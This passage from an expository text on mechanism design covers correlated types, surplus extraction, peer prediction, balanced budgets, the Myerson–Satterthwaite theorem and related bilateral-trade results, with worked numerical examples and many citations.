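Parts of the result are older. Johnson, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1990), in *Efficiency Despite Mutually Payoff-Relevant Private Information*, studied a centre with its own information and agents who choose actions as well as messages. They showed how to make any specified behaviour an equilibrium whenever the centre's information depends, "however slightly", on all the relevant private information. This is close to the case where all types hold different beliefs, but the centre's information replaces the other agents' reports. Bergemann, Morris and Takahashi (2012), in *Efficient Auctions and Interdependent Types*, separated what a type knows about values from what it believes about others, and characterised when a BIC mechanism can allocate a single good efficiently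 on a finite type space. Kuang and colleagues note that this condition is similar to theirs, and they extend it to every allocation rule.

The extension to interdependent values matters because some efficient rules fail the cycle test when types are independent. In an earlier example, a firm tested an oil field that its rival should drill if the field was large, and no payments could make the firm report the result honestly. If the rival has even a rough estimate that is correlated with the result, the firm's belief about that estimate depends on the result, and the efficient rule becomes implementable.

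### Rewarding reports that nobody can check

The theorem also applies when there is nothing to allocate. Suppose an editor wants two reviewers to review a paper honestly. A reviewer who likes the paper expects the other to like it with probability 0.8, and one who dislikes it expects this with probability 0.3. Recommending a revision takes more work than recommending a rejection, and a reviewer would need a payment of 1 to make up for the extra work. If the editor pays K times the quadratic score, a lie lowers the reviewer's expected payment by K × 2 × (0.5)² = K/2, so any K above 2 makes an honest review strictly better.

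Kuang and colleagues prove a general version for any costs of reporting. They suppose that an honest report costs one unit more than it does. Their theorem provides payments that make honesty optimal even with this extra cost, so at the true costs honesty is better than every lie by at least one unit. This extends a 2005 result by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, who assumed that all reports cost the same. The same argument also gives a result from Kandori and Matsushima's 1998 study of collusion, in which firms that cannot see each other's prices tell each other their sales.

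Honesty need not be the only equilibrium. For instance, if both reviewers always recommend rejection, each correctly expects the other to do so. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) write in *Eliciting Informed Preferences* that, to their knowledge, all mechanisms of this kind have untruthful equilibria.

### Taking the whole surplus

In the rescued rule, the low type pays, on average, exactly what the good is worth to her. With the same charges, a seller could collect the full value from both types by also selling to the high type at her value, a fixed price of 2. A high type who claimed to be low would also expect to pay 2, so she would gain nothing by lying.

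A seller can do the same in an auction. Suppose two bidders each value a good at 1 or 2, and each believes that the other has the same value with probability 2/3. In a second-price auction, a bidder with a value of 1 gains nothing. A bidder with a value of 2 gains 1 when her rival's value is 1, so her expected gain is 1/3. The seller adds a fee that depends only on the rival's bid: each bidder receives 1/3 if the rival bids 1 and pays 2/3 if he bids 2. A low bidder expects to pay 0 on average and a high bidder expects to pay 1/3, so both have an expected gain of 0. The seller's expected revenue rises from 4/3 to 5/3, which is the good's expected value to the winner. Truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy because no bidder can influence her own fee.

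*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) characterises the environments in which a seller can earn as much as if she knew every bidder's value. For a DIC mechanism, the belief vectors of each bidder's types must be linearly independent, so that a fee depending only on the rivals' reports can have any desired expected value for each type. For a BIC mechanism, it is enough that no type's belief is a weighted average of the beliefs of the bidder's other types.

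This BIC condition requires more than different beliefs. Suppose a buyer has three possible types, X, Y and Z, and a neighbour with no interest in the good also has three.

| Buyer's type | Value of the good | Probability of neighbour type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Y | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Z | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

All three beliefs differ, so every rule is implementable, even the one that gives the good only to type Z. The designer can charge 1 for the good and offer a bet to anyone who reports X or Y. A buyer who reports X receives 2.5 if the neighbour is type 1 and pays 2.5 if he is type 2, and a buyer who reports Y gets the reverse. Type X expects to win 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 by reporting truthfully, which is as much as she would gain by claiming to be Z and buying the good. The same is true of type Y. Type Z expects to break even on either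 bet, so she has no reason to report X or Y.

However, the designer must leave money to X or Y. Z's belief is the average of theirs, so the payment Z expects when she reports Z is the average of what X and Y would expect to pay for the same report. Z will take part only if she expects to pay at most 1, so at least one of X and Y could also expect to get the good for at most 1 by reporting Z. That type would gain at least 1 by lying. To prevent this, the designer must leave her at least 1, even though the rule does not give her the good.

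Kuang and colleagues state in a footnote that the two conditions are equivalent when there are two agents, but the example shows that this is not true in general. If the buyer's types are equally likely, the table comes from a common prior under which the neighbour's three types also hold different beliefs. The conditions are equivalent if each agent has only two types, because one belief can then be an average of the others only if the two beliefs are identical. If the neighbour had two types and the buyer three, each of the buyer's beliefs would be a single probability. One of the three would always lie between the other two or equal one of them, so the seller could never be sure of taking the whole surplus, whatever the buyer's values.

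Even economists who study full extraction doubt that it describes real markets. Ollár and Penta (2025), in *Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions*, quote Cremer and McLean's own view that economic intuition suggests their result is "counterfactual". Most objections in the literature concern extraction, and not all of them apply to implementation.

### How large the payments become

The payments that implement the reversed rule grow without limit as beliefs get closer together. The table shows the smallest gap between the two charges for a low report, when a high report costs nothing.

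| Low type's probability of a cost of 0 | High type's probability | Charge if the cost is 0 | Charge if the cost is ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 33.3% | 0 | 3 |
| 55% | 45% | −3.5 | 6.5 |
| 51% | 49% | −23.5 | 26.5 |
| 50.1% | 49.9% | −248.5 | 251.5 |

A similar limit applies to any two types whose expected misreport losses sum to a negative number, −c. Let D(s) be the amount by which the payment after a report of θ exceeds the payment after a report of θ′ when the others report s. Honesty requires that type θ expect D to be at most l̄(θ, θ′) and that type θ′ expect it to be at least −l̄(θ′, θ). The two types' expectations of D must therefore differ by at least c. If t is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event, their expectations can differ by at most t times the range of D, so

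max D − min D ≥ c/t.

In the reversed rule c is 1, so beliefs of 51 and 49 per cent require a range of at least 1/0.02 = 50, which is the range in the table. The scoring payments can grow faster than this as beliefs get closer. If one pair of beliefs is a distance d apart and the others are far away, a common K of G/d² makes everyone's payments proportional to 1/d². A designer would therefore do better to tailor the bets to each type.

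An agent who might have to pay 26.5 for a good worth at most 2 may not have the money. The designer can still implement the rule under this limited liability if she has enough money of her own. Subtracting an amount that depends only on the others' reports from an agent's payment does not change his incentives, so she can turn every charge into a reward. With beliefs of 51 and 49 per cent, a buyer who reports "low" could receive 23.5 if the seller's cost is 0 and nothing otherwise, and one who reports "high" could receive 26.5 if the cost is ½ and nothing otherwise. This costs the designer an average of about 12 for a low type and 13.5 for a high type.

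Limited liability is a more serious problem for a seller who wants to take the whole surplus, since she cannot give such sums away. *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman 2004) describes a result by Robert that the seller's profit changes continuously with the distribution of types when bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability. Bidders earn rents when types are independent, so they must also earn rents when types are nearly independent. As types approach independence, full extraction requires bets whose variance grows without limit, and risk-averse bidders would refuse these unless compensated for the risk. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) adds that full extraction fails if the seller must use an auction in which payments depend only on the bids, as they do in most popular formats.

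Large bets also give agents a reason to collude. With beliefs of 51 and 49 per cent, a buyer who has reported "low" is 50 better off if the seller reports a cost of 0 rather than ½. The seller's report does not affect his own payment, so the buyer could easily bribe him. Neeman credits Laffont and Martimort with showing that, when agents can collude, full extraction fails when types are nearly independent, even if the agents are risk-neutral and can pay any amount.

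Payments need not always be large, because their size depends on the gain from lying as well as on the difference in beliefs. Kosenok and Severinov (2004), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, cite work by McLean and Postlewaite on agents who are "informationally small", meaning that each agent's report adds little to what the others' reports reveal about the state of the world. Small payments are then enough to implement an efficient rule with voluntary participation.

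### Do different types hold different beliefs?

For a fixed finite number of types, the set of joint distributions under which two types of one agent hold the same belief has measure zero. Kuang and colleagues conclude that, generically, every allocation rule is implementable. By the same standard, the independent types assumed in most of the mechanism design literature are an exceptional case.

Neeman questions whether this is the right standard. An agent's type includes both her preferences and her beliefs about others, and full extraction requires that *beliefs determine preferences*, meaning that no two types may have the same beliefs but different preferences. Kosenok and Severinov consider this assumption plausible in mineral-rights auctions, because a firm's estimate of the minerals determines both its expected profit and its beliefs about its competitors. But the firm may also know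 its own drilling cost, which doesn't help it predict its competitors' estimates.

If a firm's beliefs depend only on its estimate, each possible estimate defines a belief class, which contains one type for each drilling cost. By the theorem on belief classes, the rule can depend in any way on the estimate, which is the part of the firm's information that is correlated with its rivals' types. The cycle test still applies within each class, so among firms with the same estimate, those with higher costs must not have a better chance of winning.

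In Neeman's example, two residents each value a public good at 0 or 1, and the good costs less than 1. Each resident is one of three types. The first has a value of 0 and believes the other's value is probably 0 too. The second has a value of 1 and believes the other's is probably 1. The third has a value of 0 but shares the second type's optimistic belief. The designer can use bets to learn the residents' beliefs at no expected cost to them. If only one resident is optimistic, the designer can ask her to pay for the good alone, and she will pay exactly when it is efficient. If both are optimistic, their values are independent given these beliefs, and each is tempted to let the other pay. The resulting inefficiency shrinks to zero as the third type becomes rarer. In the general model, however, the chance that voluntary contributions cover the cost of the good falls to zero as the number of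 residents grows.

Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that how often beliefs determine preferences should be judged without fixing the number of types in advance. If a designer considers two models of a market possible, she should also consider a mixture of them possible. Suppose the buyer's two types hold different beliefs in one model and the same belief in the other. Any mixture that gives both models positive weight contains all four types, including the two that share a belief, so beliefs don't determine preferences in it. Heifetz and Neeman prove that in any convex family of priors with at least one such failure, the priors in which beliefs determine preferences form a negligible subset, both in a geometric sense and in a sense that extends measure zero to infinitely many dimensions.

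For finite type sets, this property holds exactly when all types have different beliefs, so the argument applies to implementability as well as extraction. But a mixture that puts 99.9 per cent of its weight on the first model is barely worse for the designer. Each type from the first model still has beliefs that no other type shares, so she can implement the reversed rule there and, for example, sell to both types in the second model.

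In *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, Chen and Xiong (2013) reach the opposite conclusion using a topological notion of genericity, also without fixing the number of types. In *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction*, Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017) note that Chen and Xiong count extraction as nearly full even if some types keep significant surplus, as long as those types have a small total probability. Gizatulina and Hellwig show that near-full extraction from every type is topologically generic for a large class of models with a continuum of types. *Beliefs, Payoffs, Information* shows that the weaker property that beliefs determine preferences is also topologically generic, provided that the set of things about which agents form beliefs is rich enough.

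The two sides measure size differently, and a set can be large topologically but have measure zero. Heifetz and Neeman themselves show that, in a standard topology, priors with the property and priors without it lie arbitrarily close to every prior. A designer therefore has to judge a particular market by asking whether its participants know anything about their own preferences that gives them no information about anyone else, rather than by how common the property is among models.

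### What the designer has to know

Gizatulina and Hellwig agree that full extraction is unlikely in practice, but their reason is that the designer would have to know the agents' beliefs very precisely. In the reversed rule with beliefs of 51 and 49 per cent, an error of one percentage point changes a buyer's expected charge by 0.5. If the low type actually believes the seller's cost is 0 with probability 50 per cent, she expects to pay 1.5 for a good worth 1 and will claim to be the high type. With the charges of 0 and 3, the same error changes her expected payment by only 0.03.

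The most cautious response, proposed by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris in 2005, is to require that a mechanism work for all possible beliefs. The reversed rule then fails again, because both types might be certain that the seller's cost is 0, in which case no single charge works for both.

Between these extremes, the designer may know that beliefs lie within certain ranges. Suppose the low type's probability that the seller's cost is 0 is between 60 and 70 per cent, and the high type's is between 30 and 40 per cent. If reporting low means receiving 1 when the cost is 0 and paying 4 when it is ½, the low type expects to pay at most 1 for that report, and the high type would expect to pay at least 2. The reversed rule is therefore implementable for all beliefs in these ranges. But a low type who thinks that the cost is 0 with probability 70 per cent expects to pay only 0.5, so she keeps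 half the value of the good.

Ollár and Penta find the same pattern in a general model with a continuum of types. Each agent has an expectation of some feature of the others' types, such as their average cost. If this expectation is nowhere constant in the agent's own type, knowing how it changes with that type is enough for the designer to implement every allocation rule. Agents typically keep some rents, which shrink as the designer's information about beliefs improves.

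With finitely many types, a scoring rule can deter every lie if some feature of the others' reports has a different expected value for each of an agent's types. Let x(s) be that feature and m(θ) the value type θ expects. The designer pays the agent K(2m(θ)x(s) − m(θ)²) for reporting θ. If her true expectation is m and she claims m′, she loses K(m − m′)² on average, whatever else she believes, so a large enough K makes every lie unprofitable. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2022), in *Uncertainty and robustness of surplus extraction*, study a seller who knows only a set of possible beliefs for each type. They extend Cremer and McLean's condition from single beliefs to sets, and find that full extraction is then neither generically possible nor generically impossible.

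A designer who knows nothing about agents' beliefs can still elicit them with a scoring rule, under which agents expect to earn the most by forecasting honestly, whatever they believe. Camara and colleagues apply this to market research on a product that consumers do not yet know well. Participants predict the group's average stated willingness to pay, then state their own in a standard mechanism that rewards honesty. Large rewards for accurate predictions give them a reason to learn about the product. In equilibria favourable to the designer, they learn until their remaining errors are uncorrelated, so the errors cancel out in a large group and the average answer is accurate.

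The designer can do this without knowing the distribution of values, but she does not use the predictions to infer anyone's value or to make anyone report it honestly. To implement a rule like the reversed one, she would have to know which beliefs go with which values.

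## Balanced budgets and voluntary participation

So far, the designer could add her own money or keep what the agents paid. When two people bargain over a house, no one else adds or keeps money, so the budget must *balance*. This means the payments must sum to zero for every combination of reports, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. Participation must also be voluntary, so no type may expect to lose by taking part. When types are independent, the designer can meet either requirement alone for any implementable rule, but often she can't meet both.

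For voluntary participation alone, she only has to pay everyone a large enough constant. Balancing the budget takes a little more work.

### Making the agents pay one another

Suppose types are independent and some BIC mechanism implements a rule. Let p̄ᵢ(θᵢ) be agent i's expected payment after a report of θᵢ. The designer can replace the original payments with

pᵢ(θ) = p̄ᵢ(θᵢ) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ p̄ⱼ(θⱼ),

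where the sum runs over the other agents. Each agent now pays her p̄ᵢ to the others in equal shares, so the budget balances. She can't influence what the others pay her, so her incentives are the same as before.

The best-known case is the *expected-externality mechanism*, which Kenneth Arrow and, separately, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published in 1979. It implements the efficient rule when values are private. Each agent receives a payment equal to the total value the others can expect, given her report. Together with her own value, this makes her utility equal to the expected total value, apart from a term she can't influence. Under the efficient rule, she maximises that total by reporting honestly.

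Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) point out in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that the mechanism can leave some types worse off than if they had stayed out. Suppose a seller's cost is 0 or 8 and a buyer's value is 2 or 10, with all four combinations equally likely. Efficiency requires trade unless the value is 2 and the cost is 8. The buyer pays the seller the expected cost that her report imposes on him, which is 4 if she reports 10 and 0 if she reports 2. She also pays him a reward that depends on his report, which is 6 if he reports 0 and 5 if he reports 8. A buyer with a value of 2 therefore pays 5.5 on average and gets the good half the time, so she expects to lose 4.5. A seller with a cost of 8 expects to gain only 3, so he would rather stay out than refund the 4.5 she needs to take part.

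### Two values and two costs

Other payments might still work. To find out, let the buyer's value be v_L or v_H and the seller's cost c_L or c_H, with c_L < v_L < c_H < v_H and all four combinations equally likely. The expected surplus from efficient trade is

¼[(v_H − c_L) + (v_H − c_H) + (v_L − c_L)].

A buyer with the high value can claim the low one. She then gets the good half the time on the low type's terms, and her expected utility exceeds the low type's by ½(v_H − v_L). The low type must expect at least 0, so the mechanism must leave the high type at least ½(v_H − v_L). For the same reason, it must leave a seller with the low cost at least ½(c_H − c_L). Each of these types occurs half the time, so the traders need an expected utility of at least

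¼[(v_H − v_L) + (c_H − c_L)]

between them. With a balanced budget, they have only the surplus to share. Comparing the two expressions gives the condition

v_H − c_L ≥ 2(c_H − v_L).

This condition is also sufficient. If the high-value buyer and the low-cost seller get exactly these minimum utilities and the other two types get 0, nobody gains by lying. The designer can then divide any remaining surplus between the traders in fixed amounts. These payments balance on average. To make them balance exactly, let b(v) be the buyer's expected payment, s(c) the seller's expected receipt, and m their common average. The buyer pays the seller

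b(v) + s(c) − m.

This averages to b(v) for the buyer and s(c) for the seller over the other trader's types, so neither incentives nor participation change. Eilat and Paunzer (2008), in *Optimal Bilateral Trade of Multiple Objects*, credit Tilman Börgers and Peter Norman with the general result that if types are independent, a budget that balances on average can be made to balance exactly.

Suppose the costs are 0 and 6 and the values are 4 and 10. The condition holds, since 10 ≥ 2(6 − 4) = 4. No single price supports all three efficient trades, because a buyer with a value of 4 will pay at most 4 and a seller with a cost of 6 needs at least 6. But the price can depend on both reports. Let it be 5 when the value is 10 and the cost is 0, 7 when the value is 10 and the cost is 6, and 3 when the value is 4 and the cost is 0.

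| Trader | Expected utility if honest | Expected utility if lying |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer with value 10 | ½(10 − 5) + ½(10 − 7) = 4 | ½(10 − 3) = 3.5 |
| Buyer with value 4 | ½(4 − 3) = 0.5 | ½(4 − 5) + ½(4 − 7) = −2 |
| Seller with cost 0 | ½ × 5 + ½ × 3 = 4 | ½ × 7 = 3.5 |
| Seller with cost 6 | ½(7 − 6) = 0.5 | ½(5 − 6) + ½(3 − 6) = −2 |

Every type prefers honesty and expects to gain by taking part. The surplus is 4.5, and the traders need only 3.

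With costs of 0 and 8 and values of 2 and 10, the condition fails, because 10 is less than 2(8 − 2) = 12. The expected surplus is (10 + 2 + 2)/4 = 3.5, but the traders need (8 + 8)/4 = 4. This is the example from Myerson's Nobel lecture, in units of $10. In the lecture, the designer's $15 bonuses for honesty cost her $15 on average, but she could recover $10 of this by charging each trader a flat $5 to take part. The remaining $5 is the smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible.

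### A test for any rule

The same comparison works for any number of agents with independent types. We can add a node for staying out to each agent's type graph, with an arc to it from each type. The arc's length is that type's expected value from an honest report. If staying out yields 0, the most the designer can charge a type is the length of the shortest path from that type to the new node. Charging every type this maximum keeps honest reporting optimal, as in the proof of Rochet's theorem.

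A rule that passes the cycle test can therefore be implemented with a balanced budget and voluntary participation if and only if the agents' highest payments, averaged over their types, add up to at least zero. If the outcome costs money, as a bridge does, these payments must cover its expected cost. In the failing example, the buyer pays at most 6 if her value is 10 and at most 1 if it is 2, which averages 3.5. The seller must receive at least 4 whatever his cost, so there is a shortfall of 0.5.

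For trade between one buyer and one seller, Schottmüller (2023), in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, writes the test as a single inequality. Number the values and costs from lowest to highest, let ωᵢ and γⱼ be their probabilities, and let Wᵢ and Γⱼ be the probabilities of a value of at most vᵢ and a cost of at most cⱼ. If yᵢⱼ is the probability of trade, the inequality is

Σ yᵢⱼ ωᵢ γⱼ [vᵢ − (vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ)(1 − Wᵢ)/ωᵢ − cⱼ − (cⱼ − cⱼ₋₁)Γⱼ₋₁/γⱼ] ≥ 0.

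The two fractions account for the utility that the designer must leave to other types when one type trades. If a buyer with value vᵢ trades more often, all buyers with higher values gain more by imitating her, so the mechanism must leave each of them more utility. A higher value must also never lower a buyer's expected chance of trading, and a higher cost must never raise a seller's.

The inequality shows what happens as the number of types grows. Suppose each trader has N equally likely types, with possible values 1, 3, …, 2N − 1 and possible costs 0, 2, …, 2N − 2.

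| Types per trader | Expected surplus | Utility the traders need | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 6.60 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 33.8 | 66.7 | 1.97 |

Efficient trade is possible with two types but not with three or more. As the number of types N grows, the traders need almost twice the surplus they create.

### Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem

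Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that when types form a continuum, no BIC mechanism with voluntary participation and no outside subsidy can achieve efficient trade. They assume that the value and the cost are independent, that each has a continuous, positive density over an interval, and that the interiors of the two intervals overlap. The revelation principle extends the result to every unsubsidized bargaining procedure in which either trader can refuse to take part.

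Payments no longer have the slack that finitely many types allow. A buyer's utility must rise with her value at a rate equal to her chance of trading. Under efficient trade, she therefore gets the entire expected surplus from trade given her value, plus a constant. The same is true of the seller. If the two intervals are the same, the buyer with the lowest value and the seller with the highest cost create no surplus, so the constants can't be negative. Each trader then needs the entire expected surplus, which is why the ratio in the table approaches 2.

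If F₁ is the distribution function of the cost and F₂ that of the value, the smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible is

∫ (1 − F₂(t))F₁(t) dt,

where the integral runs from the lowest possible value to the highest possible cost. If both are uniform between 0 and 1, the subsidy is 1/6, as much as efficient trade is worth. Without a subsidy, the average gap between value and cost in the trades that occur must be at least 1/2, but under efficient trade it is only 1/3. The best the traders can do is to trade whenever the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4, which they achieve in the equilibrium of the double auction described earlier. This yields 9/64, or 84 per cent of the efficient surplus.

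The assumption of positive density matters, as Myerson and Satterthwaite show with an example. If the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, all equally likely, they can trade efficiently at a price of 2. Spreading even a tiny probability over the rest of the intervals [1, 4] and [0, 3] makes full efficiency impossible, but a price of 2 still captures nearly all the gains from trade. The theorem therefore does not imply that much surplus must be lost.

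Matsuo (1989), in *On incentive compatible, individually rational, and ex post efficient mechanisms*, and Kos and Manea (2009) characterised the discrete distributions for which efficient trade is possible. Flesch, Schröder and Vermeulen (2013), in *The bilateral trade model in a discrete setting*, also study a stricter requirement, that neither trader loses even after learning the other's type. For a special class of mechanisms with equally likely types, they find that efficient trade is then possible only if the number of types is small.

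As the number of buyers and sellers in a market grows, the efficiency loss shrinks towards zero. For public goods, however, Kosenok and Severinov cite a 1990 result by Mailath and Postlewaite that the probability of provision falls to zero as the number of agents grows.

### Giving up some trades

When efficient trade is impossible, the designer can restrict trades that create little surplus but a strong temptation to lie. With costs of 0 and 8 and values of 2 and 10, suppose that the (value, cost) pairs (2, 0) and (10, 8) trade only with probability q. The surplus falls from 3.5 to 2.5 + q, and the utility that the traders need falls from 4 to 4q. The largest q for which the surplus covers this utility is 5/6, which gives a surplus of 3.33.

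If the traders have several objects to trade, the designer can do better by linking them. Eilat and Pauzner study costs of 0 or 11 and values of 1 or 12, drawn independently for each object. Trading a single object yields an expected surplus of at most 3.3 out of a possible 3.5, so trading three objects separately yields at most 9.9 out of 10.5. Linking the three objects raises this to about 10.26. The linked mechanism trades efficiently unless the buyer reports a value of 1 for all three objects or the seller reports a cost of 11 for all three, in which case they trade only about a third as often as efficiency requires. A buyer who values just one object at 12 then gains much less by understating that value, because she would be reporting 1 for all three and would trade less often.

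Traders who know less about their own types can also create more surplus. In the uniform example, suppose the buyer learns only whether her value is above 1/3 and the seller only whether his cost is below 2/3. If they trade at a price of 1/2 whenever both conditions hold, the expected surplus is 4/27, or 89 per cent of the efficient surplus, compared with 84 per cent when they know their types exactly. Schottmüller calculates that this share can reach 97.5 per cent if each trader can receive one of four signals. He requires the two traders' signals to be independent, because correlated signals could achieve full efficiency.

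Deliberately damaging the good can also help. Manea and Maskin (2020), in *Can Withholding or Damage Improve Welfare in Bilateral Trade Mechanisms?*, consider a seller who values a good at s or 3 and a buyer who values it at 1 or 4, with all four combinations equally likely. If s is 0.4, no mechanism can quite achieve efficient trade. In the best mechanism, a seller with value 0.4 and a buyer with value 1 trade only five times in six, and the good is worth 2.975 on average to whoever ends up with it. If the designer could make the good worthless to the seller who values it at 0.4, that seller would be less tempted to claim a value of 3. Efficient trade would become possible, and the average would rise to 3. Manea and Maskin prove that damaging the good for the buyer never helps, and neither does destroying the good or the money.

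### Dominant strategies and posted prices

The prices of 5, 7 and 3 induce truthful reports only because the traders don't know each other's types. A buyer with a value of 10 who knew that the seller's cost was 0 would report 4 and pay 3 instead of 5.

Suppose the designer requires DIC, a balanced budget, and that neither trader ever lose from trading. When the cost is 0, the buyer gets the good whatever she reports, so both her types must pay the same price. When the value is 10, the seller sells whatever he reports, so both his types must receive the same price. So all three efficient trades must happen at the same price. No price works, because it would have to be at most 4 for the low-value buyer not to lose and at least 6 for the high-cost seller not to lose.

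Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed in 1987 that, with a continuum of types and some technical conditions, only *posted prices* satisfy these requirements. The designer sets a price, possibly at random, before the traders report, and they trade only if both accept it. In the example, the best posted price yields a surplus of 3.5, which is 1 less than the BIC mechanism yields. A price of 4 prevents trade between a buyer with value 10 and a seller with cost 6, and a price of 6 prevents trade between a buyer with value 4 and a seller with cost 0.

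With finitely many types, a random rule can produce more surplus than any posted price. Suppose the traders always trade at 5 when the value is 10 and the cost is 0. When the value is 4 and the cost is 0, they trade at 4 with probability 5/6, and when the value is 10 and the cost is 6, they trade at 6 with probability 5/6. A buyer with a value of 10 who faces a cost of 0 gets 5 by reporting truthfully and 5/6 × (10 − 4) = 5 by claiming a value of 4. A seller with a cost of 0 who faces a value of 10 also gets 5 either way. No other lie is profitable, so the mechanism is DIC, and its surplus is 4.17. *Robust bilateral trade with discrete types* shows that, when types are discrete, posted prices are the only DIC mechanisms that never cause a loss and also satisfy a condition called allocation maximality, but that other mechanisms exist without this condition.

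### Deficits and competitive prices

DIC is much easier to achieve if the budget only has to balance on average. In the same example, suppose the buyer pays 4 whenever the cost is 0, and 10 if her value is 10 and the cost is 6. The seller receives 6 whenever the buyer's value is 10, and nothing if it is 4. Efficient trade is then DIC, and neither trader loses. The designer runs a deficit of 2 when the value is 10 and the cost is 0, and a surplus of 4 in each of the other two trades, so the average surplus is 1.5.

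Traders who deal with each other repeatedly might be able to offset deficits with surpluses over time. Athey and Miller, in *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations*, study equilibria in which honesty is optimal in each period even for traders who know each other's current types. If the budget needs to balance only in expectation, efficient trade is possible when the traders value the next period at least half as much as the current one. If it must balance exactly in every period, efficiency is impossible, and for many distributions the traders can do no better than a posted price.

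The usual DIC mechanism for efficient rules is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism, which charges each agent for the value others lose because of her presence. *When Walras meets Vickrey* (Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2022) shows that its deficit depends on the range of competitive prices. When a buyer values a good at 10 and the seller values it at 0, every price between 0 and 10 is competitive. VCG gives each trader the most favourable of these prices, so the buyer pays 0, the seller receives 10, and the designer must cover the deficit of 10.

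They illustrate the general result with Leon, who owns a book, and William, who owns a stamp collection. Each wants only one object. Leon values the book at 5 and the stamps at 7, and William values the book at 3 and the stamps at 2, so they should swap. At competitive prices, the book can cost up to 1 more than the stamps, or the stamps up to 2 more than the book. VCG pays Leon 1 and William 2, so the deficit is 3. When every agent wants and owns at most one object, VCG pays each agent the largest net amount she could receive at any competitive prices. If agents can trade several objects and competitive prices exist, the deficit is at least the sum of these amounts.

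This result requires that any weighted average of an agent's possible valuations also be possible and that, whatever the others' types, some type of the agent keep exactly what she owns. Finite sets of types violate the first requirement, which is why the earlier designer needed only 2, rather than 10, when the value was 10 and the cost 0.

### Balancing by ambiguity

If nobody may keep an auction's revenue, sharing it among the bidders can make them change their bids to increase their share. Odahara (2026), in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, proposes announcing several payment rules and choosing one only after the bids are in. His method assumes that each agent judges a mechanism by the worst payment she might have to make.

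Suppose three bidders offer 9, 6 and 1 in a second-price auction, so bidder 1 owes 6. Under rule A, she pays 6 and the other two receive 3 each. Under rule B, nobody pays anything. Both rules balance the budget, and each bidder's worst case across the two rules is the original payment, which is 6 for bidder 1 and 0 for the others. The designer fixes both formulas in advance so that this holds for all possible bids. For a bidder who considers only the worst case, honesty is therefore as good as in the original auction.

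The bidders must know which rules are possible but not exactly how likely each one is. If they knew the exact probabilities and considered every rule possible, the method would work only for payment rules that already balanced. The method also requires that the original rule never run a deficit, so it can't balance the DIC payments in the trade example, which run a deficit of 2 when the value is 10 and the cost is 0.

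### Who owns what

The conflict between budget balance and voluntary participation depends on what agents give up by taking part. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners who each own a share of an asset can often allocate it efficiently under both constraints, because each partner may end up buying or selling.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends the question to two agents and two different assets. Each agent has three private values, one for each asset and one for the pair. The values lie in intervals and are independent across agents.

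| | One agent owns both assets | Each agent owns one |
|---|---|---|
| The pair is worth more than the sum of its parts | Efficiency is impossible | Efficiency can be possible |
| The pair is worth less than the sum of its parts | Efficiency can be possible | Efficiency is impossible |

An extreme case explains the first row. Suppose two patents are worthless unless one firm holds both. If each firm owns one, neither gives up anything by taking part. They can auction the pair between themselves and share the revenue, using expected payments to balance the budget. If one firm owns both, it gives up whatever the pair is worth to it, so this is the same as ordinary trade between a seller and a buyer.

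In the second row, an owner of both assets may want to sell one and keep the other, which makes participation less costly. Figueroa and Skreta don't assume that an agent can discard an unwanted asset for free, so owning both can be worse than owning one. This is reasonable for patents with maintenance fees or licences with costly obligations, but not for goods that people can throw away for free.

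### Correlated types and identifiability

If types are correlated and all types hold different beliefs, bets on the others' reports can make any rule implementable. But if the budget has to balance, another agent has to take the other side of each bet, and that agent may lie to make an honest report look false.

In the earlier example, the seller's cost is 0 or 8 and the buyer's value is 2 or 10. Suppose a buyer with a value of 10 believes there is a 60 per cent probability that the cost is 0, while a buyer with a value of 2 puts that probability at 40 per cent. Similarly, a seller with a cost of 0 believes there is a 60 per cent probability that the value is 10, while a seller with a cost of 8 puts it at 40 per cent. Each trader's two types have different beliefs, so every rule is implementable with outside money.

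With a balanced budget and voluntary participation, efficient trade is still impossible. The problem is symmetric between buyer and seller, so if any payments work, some symmetric ones do. Symmetric payments set a price of 5 for the pair (10, 0), x for (2, 0) and 10 − x for (10, 8), with no payment if there is no trade. A buyer with a value of 10 has an expected gain of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4x if she is honest and 0.6(10 − x) if she claims a value of 2. She will therefore be honest only if x is at least 3, but a buyer with a value of 2 will pay at most 2. If the 60 and 40 per cent probabilities are swapped, x only has to be at least 2, so prices of 5, 2 and 8 work.

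Kosenok and Severinov give the exact conditions under which correlation always solves the problem. One is the Crémer–McLean condition that no type's belief is a weighted average of the beliefs of the same agent's other types. The other is *identifiability*. Let P be the true distribution of type profiles and take any other distribution π of reports. Identifiability requires that there be some agent i and some type θᵢ, reported with positive probability under π, for which

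π(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) is not a weighted average of agent i's true beliefs P(θ₋ᵢ | θ′ᵢ).

If agent i were the only one lying, the others' reports when she reports θᵢ would follow such an average, weighted by how likely each of her true types is given that report. So whenever the reports follow the wrong distribution, at least one report rules out that the agent making it is the only liar.

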